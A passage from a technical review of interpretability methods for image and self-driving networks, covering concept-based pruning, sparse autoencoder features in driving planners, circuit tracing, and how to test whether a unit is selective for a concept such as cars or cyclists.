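4. Repeat with the smaller network until a stopping condition is met. This can be a target size, a minimum accuracy, a maximum number of rounds or a round in which no unit is deleted.

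They tried it on VGG-19, a general image classifier trained on ImageNet, with 26,384 photographs from RIVAL10. RIVAL10 has ten classes, including "car" and "truck", but its pictures are not road scenes. They pruned only the first two fully connected layers, which have 4,096 units each, because their implementation doesn't handle convolutional layers. Those two layers and their connections hold 86% of the network's parameters.

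| Round | Units left in the two layers | Size (MB) | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 8,192 | 574.7 | 84.8% | 90.7% | 77.1% | 74.9 |
| 1 | 4,979 | 377.4 | 81.7% | 90.7% | 74.3% | 81.5 |
| 10 | 2,329 | 214.4 | 78.3% | 90.6% | 71.3% | 89.8 |
| 30 | 1,726 | 177.0 | 76.8% | 90.4% | 69.9% | 91.9 |
| 70 | 1,420 | 159.5 | 75.2% | 90.1% | 68.5% | 92.7 |

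The first round deletes almost 40% of the units and lowers accuracy by three percentage points. After 70 rounds, which took about seven hours on a laptop, 83% of the units are gone and the file is 72% smaller. The network runs 24% faster, although more than 99% of its arithmetic takes place in the convolutional layers, which the pruning did not change. Most of the speedup probably comes from loading over 400 MB less weight data for each image.

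Pruning hardly changes precision but lowers recall by nearly nine points. The pruned network's detections are about as reliable as before, but it misses more. Formica and colleagues recommend it for applications that need confidence in a reported feature. It would be poorly suited to pedestrian detection, where missing a person is usually worse than a false alarm.

The method could be used either to preserve everything the network could do or to specialise it for a subset of concepts, and all the published figures are for specialisation. VGG-19 distinguishes 1,000 categories, but Formica and colleagues pruned and tested it for ten classes, each made from two of those categories. They gave no result for the original task, and they note that the deleted units may have contributed to other classes.

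### Why 1,420 is not the minimum

The pruning stopped at 1,420 units because each of them appeared in at least one rule, though a unit can appear in a rule without being needed. A variant that kept only enough rules to cover 95% of the training examples of each concept got down to 932 units after 25 rounds, with 74.9% accuracy. With 1,417 units left, the same variant scored 77.6%, over two points better than the default method with 1,420, so accuracy depends on which units are kept as well as how many.

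Both counts are far higher than the 50 or so units that usually sufficed to recognise a concept in AlexNet. Ten concepts at 50 units each would need only 500 units even if they shared none. The networks and layers differ, but another likely reason for the gap is that Fong and Vedaldi fitted new weights for each small group of units, whereas a pruned network uses the weights it already has.

By default, the rules come only from images that the original network classified correctly. Including the misclassified images produced fewer rules, so the first round deleted 78% of the units and lowered accuracy by 14 points. After 20 rounds, accuracy had fallen to 40%. Formica and colleagues had instead expected these images to bring more units into the rules.

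The paper's experiments compare versions of its pruning method with each other, but not with deleting units at random or deleting those with the smallest weights, so it remains unclear how much the concepts contributed.

*Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) shows why such a comparison matters. It covers vision-language-action models, which are end-to-end driving models that also process language. With heavy pruning, the average error of the planned path on the main test was about 0.95 metres, whether the researchers chose what to remove by their own method or by weight size alone. Random removal gave errors of roughly 2.7 to 3.5 metres. Selection clearly helped, but the more elaborate method had no advantage on this measure, which was the accuracy of the path and not of any concept.

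### Pruning in networks that see roads

No published work from 2025 or 2026 seems to prune a driving detector by concept, class or relevance and test it on road scenes. The closest experiments each lack one of these elements.

Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe (2025), in *Optimization of DNN-based HSI Segmentation FPGA-based SoC for ADS*, use road scenes but choose which units to prune by the size of their weights. Their segmentation network reads images from a hyperspectral camera, which records 25 bands of light instead of three colours. It labels each pixel as road, road marks, vegetation, sky or "other", a class that includes vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians.

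Before the main pruning, Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues removed between 10% and 90% of the units in one layer at a time, left the rest of the network unchanged, and measured the IoU of each class. The road class was the most robust overall, though its IoU collapsed under heavy pruning of certain layers. The IoU of road marks fell most with pruning in the first layers. The researchers suggest that those layers handle borders and shapes, which matter more for road marks than for a broad area of tarmac.

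They then pruned the whole network and retrained it afterwards. The table gives the IoU for versions that all use 8-bit numbers:

| Version | Parameters (millions) | Road | Road marks | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 31.10 | 97.7% | 88.0% | 76.6% |
| 75% fewer operations, in two rounds | 0.32 | 97.7% | 88.2% | 77.4% |
| 80% fewer operations, in two rounds | 0.26 | 93.4% | 85.9% | 62.4% |
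| 80% fewer operations, in one round | 0.59 | 96.6% | 81.0% | 75.4% |

The network performed as well as before with only about 1% of its parameters left, but slightly harsher pruning caused a sharp drop. Road marks lost most when the pruning was done in one large round, and the class containing vehicles and pedestrians lost most when it was done in two smaller rounds. An overall score would not show which class had lost most. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues propose class-aware pruning, which would prune less heavily in the layers to which a vulnerable class is sensitive, but they have not tested it.

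*Visual Detector Compression via Location-Aware Discriminant Analysis* (2025) uses a criterion closer to pruning by class. It keeps the parts of a detector that help to tell classes apart and locate objects, and removes the rest. Driving is one motive for the work. The example pictures come from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and show the pruned detectors attending more to the relevant objects.

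Shukla and Tapas (2026), in *Explainability-Inspired Layer-Wise Pruning of Deep Neural Networks for Efficient Object Detection*, computed a relevance-like score by multiplying each activation by the gradient of the detector's error with respect to that activation. They switched off 5% of whole layers instead of individual units, and also tested on COCO. They report a better balance of accuracy and speed than pruning by weight size. But pruning by weight size preserved accuracy better in four of the five detectors they tabulate, and the detectors were weak even before pruning, with an average precision of about 0.15 out of 1. It is still unclear whether relevance is a good criterion for pruning detectors.

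### What a surviving concept proves

If a network still recognises cars after pruning, the remaining units and the unpruned layers are together enough to do so at the measured accuracy on the kind of images tested. The network therefore didn't need the deleted units to reach that accuracy.

The units that remain after pruning need not be selective. If pruning left only the tyre, glass and low-shape units from the earlier example, the network could still identify cars, though none of the three is a car unit. Concept-based pruning is especially likely to keep such units, because its rules can use a unit whose low activation only rules something else out.

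Pruning may even make units less selective. *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* (2025) examines the patterns that a general image classifier uses for "parachute". With up to 20% of the network pruned, the main patterns still showed parachutes. Beyond 30%, they increasingly included unrelated things, and at 70% they were much less pure. The researchers suggest that heavy pruning forces the network to represent different patterns with fewer activations. This resembles the superposition in the toy example with three concepts and two units.

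*Smaller is Better* (Suwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that, after traffic-sign classifiers were pruned, heatmaps of the pixels that mattered to a decision were more focused and more faithful to the network's behaviour. This is compatible with the previous finding, despite appearing to be its opposite, because a heatmap can concentrate on the sign even if every unit contributing to it responds to several things.

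The fact that a network still works after pruning also doesn't show that the remaining units were the only ones carrying the concept. Suppose units 8 and 9 respond identically to cars. The network still works if only one of them is deleted, so either deletion alone would give a misleading picture of where "car" is stored. A better test is to delete the kept units and retain the others, which Bau and colleagues did with their 20 ski-resort units.

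Even after a concept's unit is deleted, traces of the concept may remain in a form that the existing network doesn't use. *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (2025) describes how to delete the one latent entry that training had tied to a concept. The researchers expect the concept to have left an imprint on the other entries that may still be detectable, but they don't report measuring it.

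Retraining weakens even the claim that the kept units were enough. It changes their weights, so units that had little to do with cars can learn to represent cars. The result then shows that a network of that size can do the task, but not that those units represented the concept in the original network. This limitation applies to the road-marks result of 88.2%, because Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues retrained the pruned network. Their layer-by-layer test is better evidence about the original network because they left the other layers unchanged. Formica and colleagues describe no retraining, so the limitation doesn't apply to their result either.

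An engineer who has to retrain a pruned network can add a control by also training it from fresh random weights. If the control does just as well, the retrained network's performance is not evidence of what the kept units originally represented. This could well happen, since Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues cite earlier work in which pruned networks with fresh random weights performed even better.

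A pruned network can also match the original's accuracy but behave differently. In *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026) split trained classifiers into smaller parts and compared their decisions with the original's on inputs close to a *decision boundary*, where a small change would alter the predicted class. The parts of language models largely made the same decisions as the original on these inputs, but the parts of vision models often didn't. On a road, such an input might be a distant pedestrian whom the original network only just detects. The original and the pruned network could get the same score on a test set with few such pedestrians, even if only the original detects them.

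## Splitting mixed units into sparse features

Each unit that remains after pruning may still respond to several concepts. A sparse autoencoder, trained on the activations of one layer, is meant to separate them. It rewrites the activations as a sum of a few directions from a learned *dictionary*. Each direction is a *sparse feature*, and ideally each concept has its own feature.

### Rewriting four numbers

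Suppose a layer has four units, and their activations for one image are 1.36, 1.48, 0.80 and 0.60. A dictionary of six features could rewrite them like this:

1. The *encoder* computes a score for each feature, as a weighted sum of the four activations.
2. The autoencoder keeps the *k* highest scores, here two, and sets the others to zero.
3. The *decoder* multiplies each remaining score by its feature's direction and adds the results. The sum is an approximate copy of the four activations.
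4. In training, a *reconstruction loss* adds up the squared differences between the copy and the original, and the weights of the encoder and decoder change to reduce it.

| Feature (invented) | Direction over the four units | Score | After keeping two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead | 0.6, 0.8, 0, 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Yellow marking | 0, 0, 0.8, 0.6 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Traffic light | 0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | 0.72 | 0 |
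| Pedestrian | 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.64 | 0 |
| Kerb | 0.8, −0.6, 0, 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Wet road | 0, 0, 0.6, −0.8 | 0.00 | 0 |

The copy is 2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) + 1 × (0, 0, 0.8, 0.6), which equals (1.2, 1.6, 0.8, 0.6). It differs from the original by 0.16 in the first unit and 0.12 in the second, so the loss is 0.04. The encoder here uses the same directions as the decoder to keep the arithmetic short, but a real encoder usually learns its own weights.

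Unit 1 takes part in four of the six features, so its activation of 1.36 is hard to interpret by itself. The two remaining scores, for a car ahead and a yellow marking, are easier to interpret. An engineer can also edit them. Setting "car ahead" to zero changes the copy to (0, 0, 0.8, 0.6), and the rest of the network then uses this edited copy instead of the original activations.

Training rewards accurate reconstruction of the network's activations from few features. The loss doesn't refer to concepts, so someone has to check afterwards whether those features match anything a person could name.

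Keeping only the highest scores can also leave some features unused. A feature that never reaches the top *k* doesn't affect the copy, so the reconstruction loss never corrects it. Such features are called *dead*. One remedy is to add a loss term that raises the scores of long-inactive features until they can reach the top *k*. Another is to train the dead features to reproduce whatever the copy missed.

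### A dictionary for an object detector

In *BlueGlass*, Nandigramwar, Qutub and Scholl (2025) trained a top-*k* dictionary on Grounding DINO, a general object detector that detects objects described in words. To name a feature, they looked at the 64 detections in COCO's photographs that activated it most. They found features for kinds of animals, people playing outdoors and parts of objects, although the detector's training labels did not include parts.

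One feature responded to hands. It was often active when the detector reported a knife or a mobile phone, even if the object was missing or hard to see. Nandigramwar and colleagues suspect that the detector sometimes uses the hand as a shortcut, but they didn't remove the feature to see whether the false knife detections disappeared. Dreyer and colleagues did run such a test on the dog units behind the frisbee detections, so their evidence is stronger.

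Driving is one motivation for their work, and they measured the detector's accuracy on road images from BDD100K. But they named the features using COCO, so their examples don't show how finely such a dictionary would divide cars or lane markings into separate features.

### Dictionaries in two driving models

*Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026) applied the method to two end-to-end driving models, GTRS and iPad. Both propose many paths for the next few seconds, score each one and choose the best.

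*Generalized Trajectory Scoring for End-to-end Multimodal Planning* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) introduced GTRS, which combines a fixed list of 8,192 paths with 100 it generates for the scene. GTRS has a separate output, or *head*, for each aspect of good driving, such as avoiding collisions, staying on the road and obeying traffic lights. The model in *iPad* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) starts with a set of rough paths and refines them over several rounds, each time looking up the parts of the camera images that lie along the paths. It then predicts a single overall score for each path.

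Motzkus and Bernhard placed the dictionary at the last layer before scoring, where each candidate path has its own hidden vector. This layer combines information from the cameras with the car's speed, acceleration and route command, and the scores depend directly on it.

The position affects what a feature can mean. A car unit in a perception network has one activation map per image, but a feature here has one activation per candidate path. Its value can therefore differ between a path that continues behind the car ahead and one that turns off before reaching it. A feature called "car ahead" could represent the car itself or that a car blocks the path. An engineer could distinguish these by comparing the feature's activations across many paths in the same scene.

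### Choosing the size of the dictionary

Motzkus and Bernhard trained twelve dictionaries on GTRS, using the standard top-*k* version and two variants. In a *Matryoshka* dictionary, the first few features must produce a usable copy of the activation by themselves, and so must a series of larger groups, each containing the one before. This tends to put general features first and specific ones later. In an *archetypal* dictionary, every direction must be a weighted average of real activation vectors.

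They judged the dictionaries partly by how well the features represent the car's own state (its speed, acceleration and route command). The *best single match* is each quantity's strongest correlation with any one feature, averaged over the quantities. The *combined read-out* measures how well a weighted sum of all the features predicts the same quantities on drives not used for fitting. It includes a penalty if the features also reveal which drive a scene came from, because that suggests memorisation.

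| Type | Features | Kept (*k*) | Dead | Variation reproduced | Best single match | Combined read-out | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-*k* | 64 | 16 | 7.8% | 96.5% | 0.710 | 0.823 | 0.485 |
| Top-*k* | 128 | 32 | 8.6% | 98.1% | 0.757 | 0.845 | 0.418 |
| Top-*k* | 256 | 64 | 0% | 99.5% | 0.845 | 0.910 | 0.497 |
| Top-*k* | 1,024 | 64 | 6.9% | 99.0% | 0.801 | 0.893 | 0.510 |
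| Top-*k* | 1,024 | 128 | 4.5% | 99.2% | 0.760 | 0.903 | 0.552 |
| Matryoshka | 256 | 64 | 23.8% | 99.0% | 0.615 | 0.882 | 0.494 |
| Matryoshka | 1,024 | 128 | 16% | 99.6% | 0.785 | 0.911 | 0.524 |
| Archetypal | 1,024 | 128 | 16.3% | 87.3% | 0.532 | 0.444 | 0.151 |

The driving score is for GTRS with the dictionary's copy in place of the original activations. Without any dictionary, GTRS scored 0.524.

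Motzkus and Bernhard chose the top-*k* dictionary with 256 features. It has the best single match and no dead features, and its combined read-out of 0.9104 is almost equal to the largest Matryoshka dictionary's 0.9105. With 1,024 features and *k* at 128, the single match drops to 0.760 while the combined read-out barely changes, so the information is still there but spread over more features. Part of the drop in single match comes from the larger *k*, since 1,024 features with *k* at 64 have a single match of 0.801.

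The advantage of small dictionaries may not extend to other networks or concepts. In CLIP, a general network that matches images with text, *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that larger dictionaries contain more features with a single meaning. The two results are compatible because they come from different measurements. GTRS receives speed and route command as inputs and doesn't have to recognise them in an image, so a dictionary that isolates them well may still mix cars with buses. An engineer who wants car and lane features should compare dictionaries by how well they isolate cars and lanes.

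The chosen dictionary is also not very sparse. Up to 64 of its 256 features can be active for each path, so a reader has to consider up to a quarter of the dictionary at once. Motzkus and Bernhard recommend a layer of about 256 entries. If the GTRS layer has that size, the dictionary has no more features than the layer has units. The dictionary could still find better directions than the units provide, but it couldn't give each of 400 superposed concepts its own feature.

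### Cars ahead and yellow lines

Motzkus and Bernhard named the features by grouping those with similar activations and looking at the scenes that activated each group most. One group responded to intersections and lane markings, another to following other vehicles, and a third to straight roads. They also used Concept Relevance Propagation to see which parts of the camera image affected a path's score through a given feature.

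Several features responded to a car ahead, but they differed in how sensitive they were to its distance, type and colour, much like the lamp units in the 2014 scene classifier. An engineer who wants to monitor cars would therefore still have to assemble a group of features.

In one scene that Motzkus and Bernhard examined closely, features 191 and 170 both highlighted the car ahead. The model's input image showed two moments side by side, and each feature picked out the car at a different moment. They take this as a hint that the model distinguishes the two moments. But each moment always occupies the same half of the image, so the features may only distinguish left from right. Feature 38 responded to a car ahead on a particular kind of road layout.

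Feature 162 responded to yellow road markings at left turns. It was strongly active in the same scene, where a left turn was possible, but it lowered the score of the straight path the model chose. The features therefore ranked differently by activation than by contribution, as did the units in Dreyer and colleagues' tests.

People assigned these names by looking at example images. Motzkus and Bernhard don't report an IoU, a precision or a count of the scenes in which a feature was active without its concept, so the names are no better tested than those based on any other set of top images. They also point out that a dictionary doesn't guarantee a clear concept for every feature. They add that the heatmaps can mislead, because features for weather or lighting have no particular place in the image and the design of GTRS tends to produce strong false signals in the image centre.

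A more direct test on the iPad model removed one input at a time. Removing the rear camera left the feature activations unchanged and had no measurable effect on the model's predictions. This kind of test can reveal an input the model doesn't use without anyone having to name a feature.

### From features to driving scores

Removing each feature in turn and rerunning the rest of the model would show which features affect which heads, but this takes a lot of computation when there are many features, scenes and paths. Motzkus and Bernhard therefore first estimate the effects with less computation, then run the exact test only on the most promising features.

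The estimate is *attribution patching*. For one path, it approximates how much higher or lower a head's output is with a feature at its current activation than it would be with the feature at its average:

```
estimated effect = slope × (activation − average activation)
```

The slope is how much the head's output changes for a small change in the feature, and a single backward pass through the network gives the slopes for all features. If a "car ahead" feature has an activation of 3 and an average of 1, and the slope for the collision head is −0.2, the estimated effect is (3 − 1) × −0.2 = −0.4. The method averages the size of these effects over many samples.

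*Activation patching* actually sets the feature to its average value, reruns the rest of the network and measures how much the head's output changes. Motzkus and Bernhard do this for twice as many features as they want to keep.

The exact test can correct the estimate because a slope only describes small changes. Suppose a head computes 1 − 0.4 × the feature and replaces negative results with zero. At an activation of 3, the result is −0.2, so the head outputs 0. Small changes in the feature don't alter that output, so the slope and the estimated effect are both zero. But setting the feature to its average of 1 raises the output to 0.6. If this happened in most samples, the feature might never be given the exact test, because the estimate is used to choose which features to test.

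A threshold then keeps a link between a feature and a head only if its effect exceeds a chosen fraction of the strongest effect on that head. The remaining links form a *circuit*, a small map of which features influence which outputs.

Motzkus and Bernhard drew such a circuit for the "car ahead" features in GTRS, using the ten samples that activated each feature most. The features affected every head, including those for progress, lane keeping and traffic lights. The threshold may have contributed to this result because it is relative to the strongest effect on each head. If the comparison included only the "car ahead" features, every head would keep at least one link, however weak. The samples are also extreme cases, so the effects could be smaller in ordinary traffic.

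The most interesting link is from feature 58, one of the "car ahead" features, to the traffic-light head. Motzkus and Bernhard explain it as a correlation in the data, since a car close ahead often means an intersection or a traffic light. There may also be a more direct reason. A path that stays behind a car waiting at a red light can't cross the stop line, so the car ahead is good evidence that the path obeys the light. Either way, the dependence could matter when the driving model's own car is first in the queue, with no car ahead. An engineer could test this with pairs of scenes with the same red light, one with a car waiting at it and one without.

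Another reason the traffic-light head is hard to interpret is that it gives its highest score when there is no traffic light, so a high output means only that the model detected no sign of a violation. Motzkus and Bernhard suggest that future models should predict violations directly, because methods that trace strong activations work best when a strong output means that something is present.

When Motzkus and Bernhard recomputed the circuit for paths likely to hit the car ahead, the same features influenced the two collision heads much more strongly. This further supports the labels, because a feature that tracked only the general look of a busy road would be less likely to show this increase.

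### Removing features 177, 59 and 71

Motzkus and Bernhard then tried to improve the driving by removing features. They chose feature 177 because it had a negative influence on several heads, and features 59 and 71 because both were closely correlated with 177 and also influenced several heads. They set all three to zero in every scene, without retraining, and scored the paths that GTRS chose.

The score comes from NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recordings of real drives. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, give its formula for one scene:

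```
score = no collision × on the road × right direction × traffic lights
        × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision
           + 2 × lane keeping + 2 × comfort A + 2 × comfort B) / 16
```

Each part lies between 0 and 1. The first four are multiplied, so leaving the road reduces the score to zero, unless the human driver in the recording did the same.

| | With the dictionary | After removing the three features |
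|---|---|---|
| Driving score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |
| Time to collision | 0.900 | 0.967 |
| No collision at fault | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| On the road | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Right direction | 0.894 | 0.965 |
| Traffic lights | 0.999 | 0.999 |

The driving score rose by 0.096, exceeding the 0.524 of the original network without a dictionary. The planner made less progress but stayed on the road more often, and Motzkus and Bernhard conclude that they traded rapid progress for safety.

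Removing these three features changed the chosen paths, so the heads depend on what the features carry. But Motzkus and Bernhard name no concept for any of the three, so the result isn't evidence about cars or lane markings. It also doesn't show that the features represented a mistake the model had learned, because a more cautious planner can score higher for other reasons.

Suppose a fast planner has a progress of 0.8 and leaves the road in two scenes out of ten, while a slow one has a progress of 0.5 and never leaves it. If everything else is perfect, the fast planner scores 0.9375 in eight scenes and zero in two, for an average of 0.75. The slow one averages 0.84. Published results show similar trade-offs. On Cao and colleagues' leaderboard from March 2026, the planner ZTRS had a progress of about 0.65 and scored 0.481, while LTFv6 had a progress of over 0.84 and scored 0.319. *Driving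 on Registers* (2026) notes that shorter, less aggressive paths suit the unfamiliar scenes in this benchmark. However, the leader made the most progress of all, helped by perfect information about its surroundings, so a high score doesn't require slow driving.

A fair comparison would therefore make the original GTRS more cautious in a simpler way, such as giving predicted progress less weight when it chooses a path. If that also raised the score to 0.593, removing the features would have no special advantage.

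Motzkus and Bernhard also don't report what happens when they remove three random features. Setting any feature to zero changes the hidden vector, and some changes may make GTRS drive more cautiously whatever the features represent. Removing a few hundred random sets of three, with activations similar to those of the chosen features, would show how unusual a gain of 0.096 is. Their circuit method replaced features with their averages, so repeating the removal with averages would show whether the gain depends on setting the features to zero.

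The scores in the dictionary table suggest that gains can be accidental. With 1,024 features, *k* at 128 and no features removed, GTRS scored 0.552, which is 0.028 above the original network. The only change was that a slightly inaccurate copy replaced the original activations. Among the top-*k* dictionaries, the one with 128 features scored lower than the one with 64, although its copies were more accurate. Scores for these dictionaries ranged from 0.418 to 0.552, a wider spread than the gain of 0.096.

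Motzkus and Bernhard say they tested on the NAVSIM evaluation dataset, but they don't say which part of NAVSIM that is or whether they chose the features on the same scenes. If they did, the gain is probably somewhat too high, because the choice could fit peculiarities of those scenes. Choosing the features on one set of drives and testing their removal on another would show whether the gain is inflated.

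Their starting point also looks weak. On Navhard, NAVSIM's set of difficult scenes, Li and colleagues' single GTRS models stayed on the road in 95% to 98% of the original scenes and 89% to 91% of the computer-generated continuations. Motzkus and Bernhard's version with the dictionary did so in 75%, rising to 88% after the removal. The test scenes may differ, and we can't tell how much of the problem the dictionary itself caused, because Motzkus and Bernhard give only the overall score for the model without it. The on-road rate can't be worked out from that score. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) points out that an earlier version of the score multiplies its components in each scene before averaging, so multiplying the components' averages doesn't give the overall score.

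### Does a sparse feature count as a unit?

For monitoring, a sparse feature works much like a concept-specific unit. It has an activation for each input, which an engineer can compare with a label, and setting it to zero can change what the network does. But it is a direction picked out by a second network, not a separate part of the original one, and a different second network might pick out other directions.

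*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) concludes that a dictionary's functional behaviour doesn't guarantee reproducible features, and cites earlier work that found different features in autoencoders trained on the same data. A dictionary could copy the activations of GTRS almost perfectly and still contain a "car ahead" feature that disappears when someone retrains the dictionary. The units of a finished network don't have this problem because they are fixed.

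Inserting the dictionary also changes the system it is supposed to explain. The 256-feature dictionary lowered the driving score from 0.524 to 0.497, even though it reproduced 99.5% of the variation in the activations. The missing 0.5% may contain something that affects driving, or the heads may be sensitive to small errors. If engineers use the dictionary only to observe, driving stays the same, but the features then describe an approximation of what the network uses. If they insert it to remove features, they have built a new planner, and any safety test has to cover that planner.

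*Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats the features of general image networks as hypotheses to test with controlled experiments. This approach also makes sense for driving features. Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) took a step towards this in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, using edited images and a planner trained on Waymo data.

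To check the "car ahead" features in GTRS, an engineer could first train the dictionary several times from different random starting weights and keep only the features that reappear with nearly the same direction. The engineer could then treat those features as candidate car units and score them against labelled scenes, including scenes where a van, a bus or an empty road replaces the car.

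## Checking that the units respond to their concept and to little else

When someone labels a unit or sparse feature "car" after looking at example images, the label is a guess. To check it, an engineer needs to measure how often the unit responds when a car is present and how often it responds when there is no car. Many published labels come with evidence on only one of these rates.

### A selectivity test, step by step

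Suppose an engineer believes that a unit in a driving network responds to cyclists. A test of that belief could go like this:

1. Fix the concept and the threshold in advance. The definition has to settle borderline cases, such as a bicycle without a rider. The threshold is the activation above which the unit counts as firing, and the engineer chooses it using older images.
2. Collect fresh images with and without cyclists, from drives that played no part in finding the unit.
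3. Have people label the images without seeing the activations.
4. Run the network and count the hits, misses and false alarms.
5. Calculate the recall, the precision and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of frames without a cyclist on which the unit fires.

Say the unit fires on 95% of frames with a cyclist and 5% of the rest, and cyclists appear in 2% of frames. In 10,000 frames, the counts would be:

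| | Unit fires | Unit doesn't fire |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclist in the frame (200) | 190 | 10 |
| No cyclist (9,800) | 490 | 9,310 |

Only 190 of the 680 firings are correct, a precision of about 28%. On a test set with equal numbers of frames with and without cyclists, the same unit would have had a precision of 95%. To reach 90% precision on the road, it could fire falsely in no more than 21 of the 9,800 frames without cyclists, or about 0.2%.

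A precision of 28% would be far too low to trigger automatic braking, but the unit could still help select frames for people to review, because a frame on which it fires is 14 times as likely to contain a cyclist as a random frame.

### How many frames the test needs

With only 200 cyclist frames, the measured recall could be off by several percentage points. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, derive a limit on the error:

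```
largest likely error = √( ln(2 / δ) / (2n) )
```

Here δ is the accepted risk that the true error is larger, and *n* is the number of images that count towards the measure. For recall, these are the images that contain the concept, and for precision they are the images on which the unit fires.

Estimating recall to within 10 percentage points, with a 5% risk of a larger error, takes 185 cyclist frames, or about 9,250 random frames if cyclists appear in 2% of them. Estimating precision equally well takes only about 2,700 random frames, because the unit fires on 6.8% of frames. When Yan and colleagues simulated a concept present in 0.1% of images, estimates of recall were also much less accurate than estimates of precision.

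It is cheaper to collect cyclist frames separately. The engineer can then measure recall on those frames and the false-alarm rate on the others, and combine the two using the share of cyclists expected on the road:

```
precision = recall × share
            / (recall × share + false-alarm rate × (1 − share))
```

The error limit also shows why it matters to fix the concept in advance. Someone who tries 1,000 labels on a unit and keeps the best one is likely to get a score inflated by chance. To guarantee the same accuracy for all 1,000 labels, Yan and colleagues divide δ by 1,000, which raises the number of images needed from 185 to 530.

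The calculation assumes that the images are independent, but video frames usually aren't. Fifty consecutive frames of one cyclist provide little more evidence than a single frame, so counting separate encounters with cyclists is safer.

### Separating the car from the road

Cars, tarmac and lane markings usually appear together in driving footage, so a tarmac unit can pass for a car unit, as in the decision-tree example. The test needs images in which they come apart. The firing rates below are invented:

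| Images | Unit that responds to tarmac | Unit that responds to cars |
|---|---|---|
| Car on a road | 98% | 92% |
| Empty road | 97% | 6% |
| Car parked on grass | 4% | 88% |
| Grass without a car | 2% | 3% |

If 88% of the footage showed a car on a road, 10% an empty road and 1% each of the other two, the tarmac unit would detect cars with a recall of 97% and a precision of 90%. Its recall would be higher than the car unit's 92%. The second and third rows clearly show that it responds to tarmac rather than cars.

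Testing a lane-marking unit on roads with worn or missing markings shows whether it responds to the paint or to the general layout of a road. Tar seams, kerbs and the stripes of a pedestrian crossing show whether it responds to any long, bright edge. An engineer should report the firing rate for each group separately, since an overall average depends on how many images of each group are in the test.

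### What the strongest images hide

People often name a unit by looking at the images that activate it most. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) measured how much of a unit's effect these images account for. They set each unit of ResNet-50, a general image classifier, to zero and recorded how the network's accuracy and error changed on each image. On average, the 15 images that activated a unit most accounted for only 0.26% of its total effect. The top tenth of images accounted for 31%, and the top half for 77%.

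As in the toy networks, a unit's weaker activations can also have a different meaning from its strong ones. One ResNet-50 unit responded strongly to snow and skiing and more weakly to dog-like animals, so a threshold low enough to detect most of the snow might also pick up many dogs.

Looking at the images that activate a unit most strongly also fails to show what the unit misses. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a unit that responds to all pets and nothing else. The label "animal" passes this check perfectly because every image that activates the unit shows an animal, even though the unit ignores bears and flamingos. The reverse check, which runs images of the labelled concept through the network, doesn't show what else activates the unit. The label "dog" passes perfectly because the unit fires for every dog, even though it also fires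 for cats.

Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures for these weaknesses. They took labels that fitted a unit well, then either deleted half of the positive labels at random or doubled their number by adding positive labels to random images. A sound measure should give a lower score in both cases. Only five did so reliably, including IoU and the F1 score, which count both misses and false alarms.

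Oikarinen and colleagues say that passing their tests is a minimum requirement. The F1 score, for instance, still depends on the mix of images. For the cyclist unit, it is 0.95 on a balanced test set and 0.43 on the road.

### Are there any object detectors?

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) argue in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* that image classifiers don't learn object detectors in their hidden layers. They ran 721,536 correctly classified ImageNet photographs through AlexNet and examined about 5,200 units in its last three hidden layers.

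One unit seemed to detect Monarch butterflies. Of the 60 photographs that activated it most, 59 (98%) showed Monarchs, above the 75% that Zhou and colleagues required in 2014. But the collection contained 1,241 photographs of Monarchs, so a threshold that admits only those top 60 has a recall of 5%. The unit didn't respond at all to 72 of the Monarch photographs. Gale and colleagues then chose the threshold with the largest gap between recall and false-alarm rate, which was 82 percentage points. Over 99% of the photographs above that threshold still didn't show Monarchs.

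None of the three units with the highest Network Dissection scores for "bus" in two newer networks, GoogLeNet and VGG-16, met the 75% criterion. When people looked at images generated to activate AlexNet's units as strongly as possible, they consistently saw an object for fewer than 5% of the hidden units tested.

The most important reply is that Monarchs were rare in the test. Only one photograph in 581 showed one, so even a small false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than hits. On a test set with equal numbers of Monarchs and other images, a gap of 82 points guarantees a precision of at least 85%. If the concept were a car that appeared in 90% of frames, the precision would be at least 98%. The balanced accuracy that Bau and colleagues reported for their airplane unit also gives equal weight to images with and without airplanes, so the unit's precision would be much lower in a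 collection where airplanes were rare.

A second reply is that Gale and colleagues compared units only with the classes that AlexNet was trained to name. A unit that responded perfectly to wheels would be a poor detector of every vehicle class. Gale and colleagues accept that some units respond strongly to unknown features that are more common in one class than in others. ImageNet also gives each photograph only one label, so a response to a bus in the background of a photograph labelled "traffic light" would count as a false alarm.

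Gale and colleagues concede that what counts as an object detector depends partly on how the term is defined. One standard they consider reasonable is that a unit should have more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. The cyclist unit would meet this standard on a balanced test set but not on the road, where it has 190 hits and 490 false alarms. So their results don't rule out useful units for common things like cars, but they give good reason to distrust any single unit labelled with something rare. Gale and colleagues also tested units only one at a time, so their results don't show how well a group would do.

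### From error margins to a car unit that isn't selective

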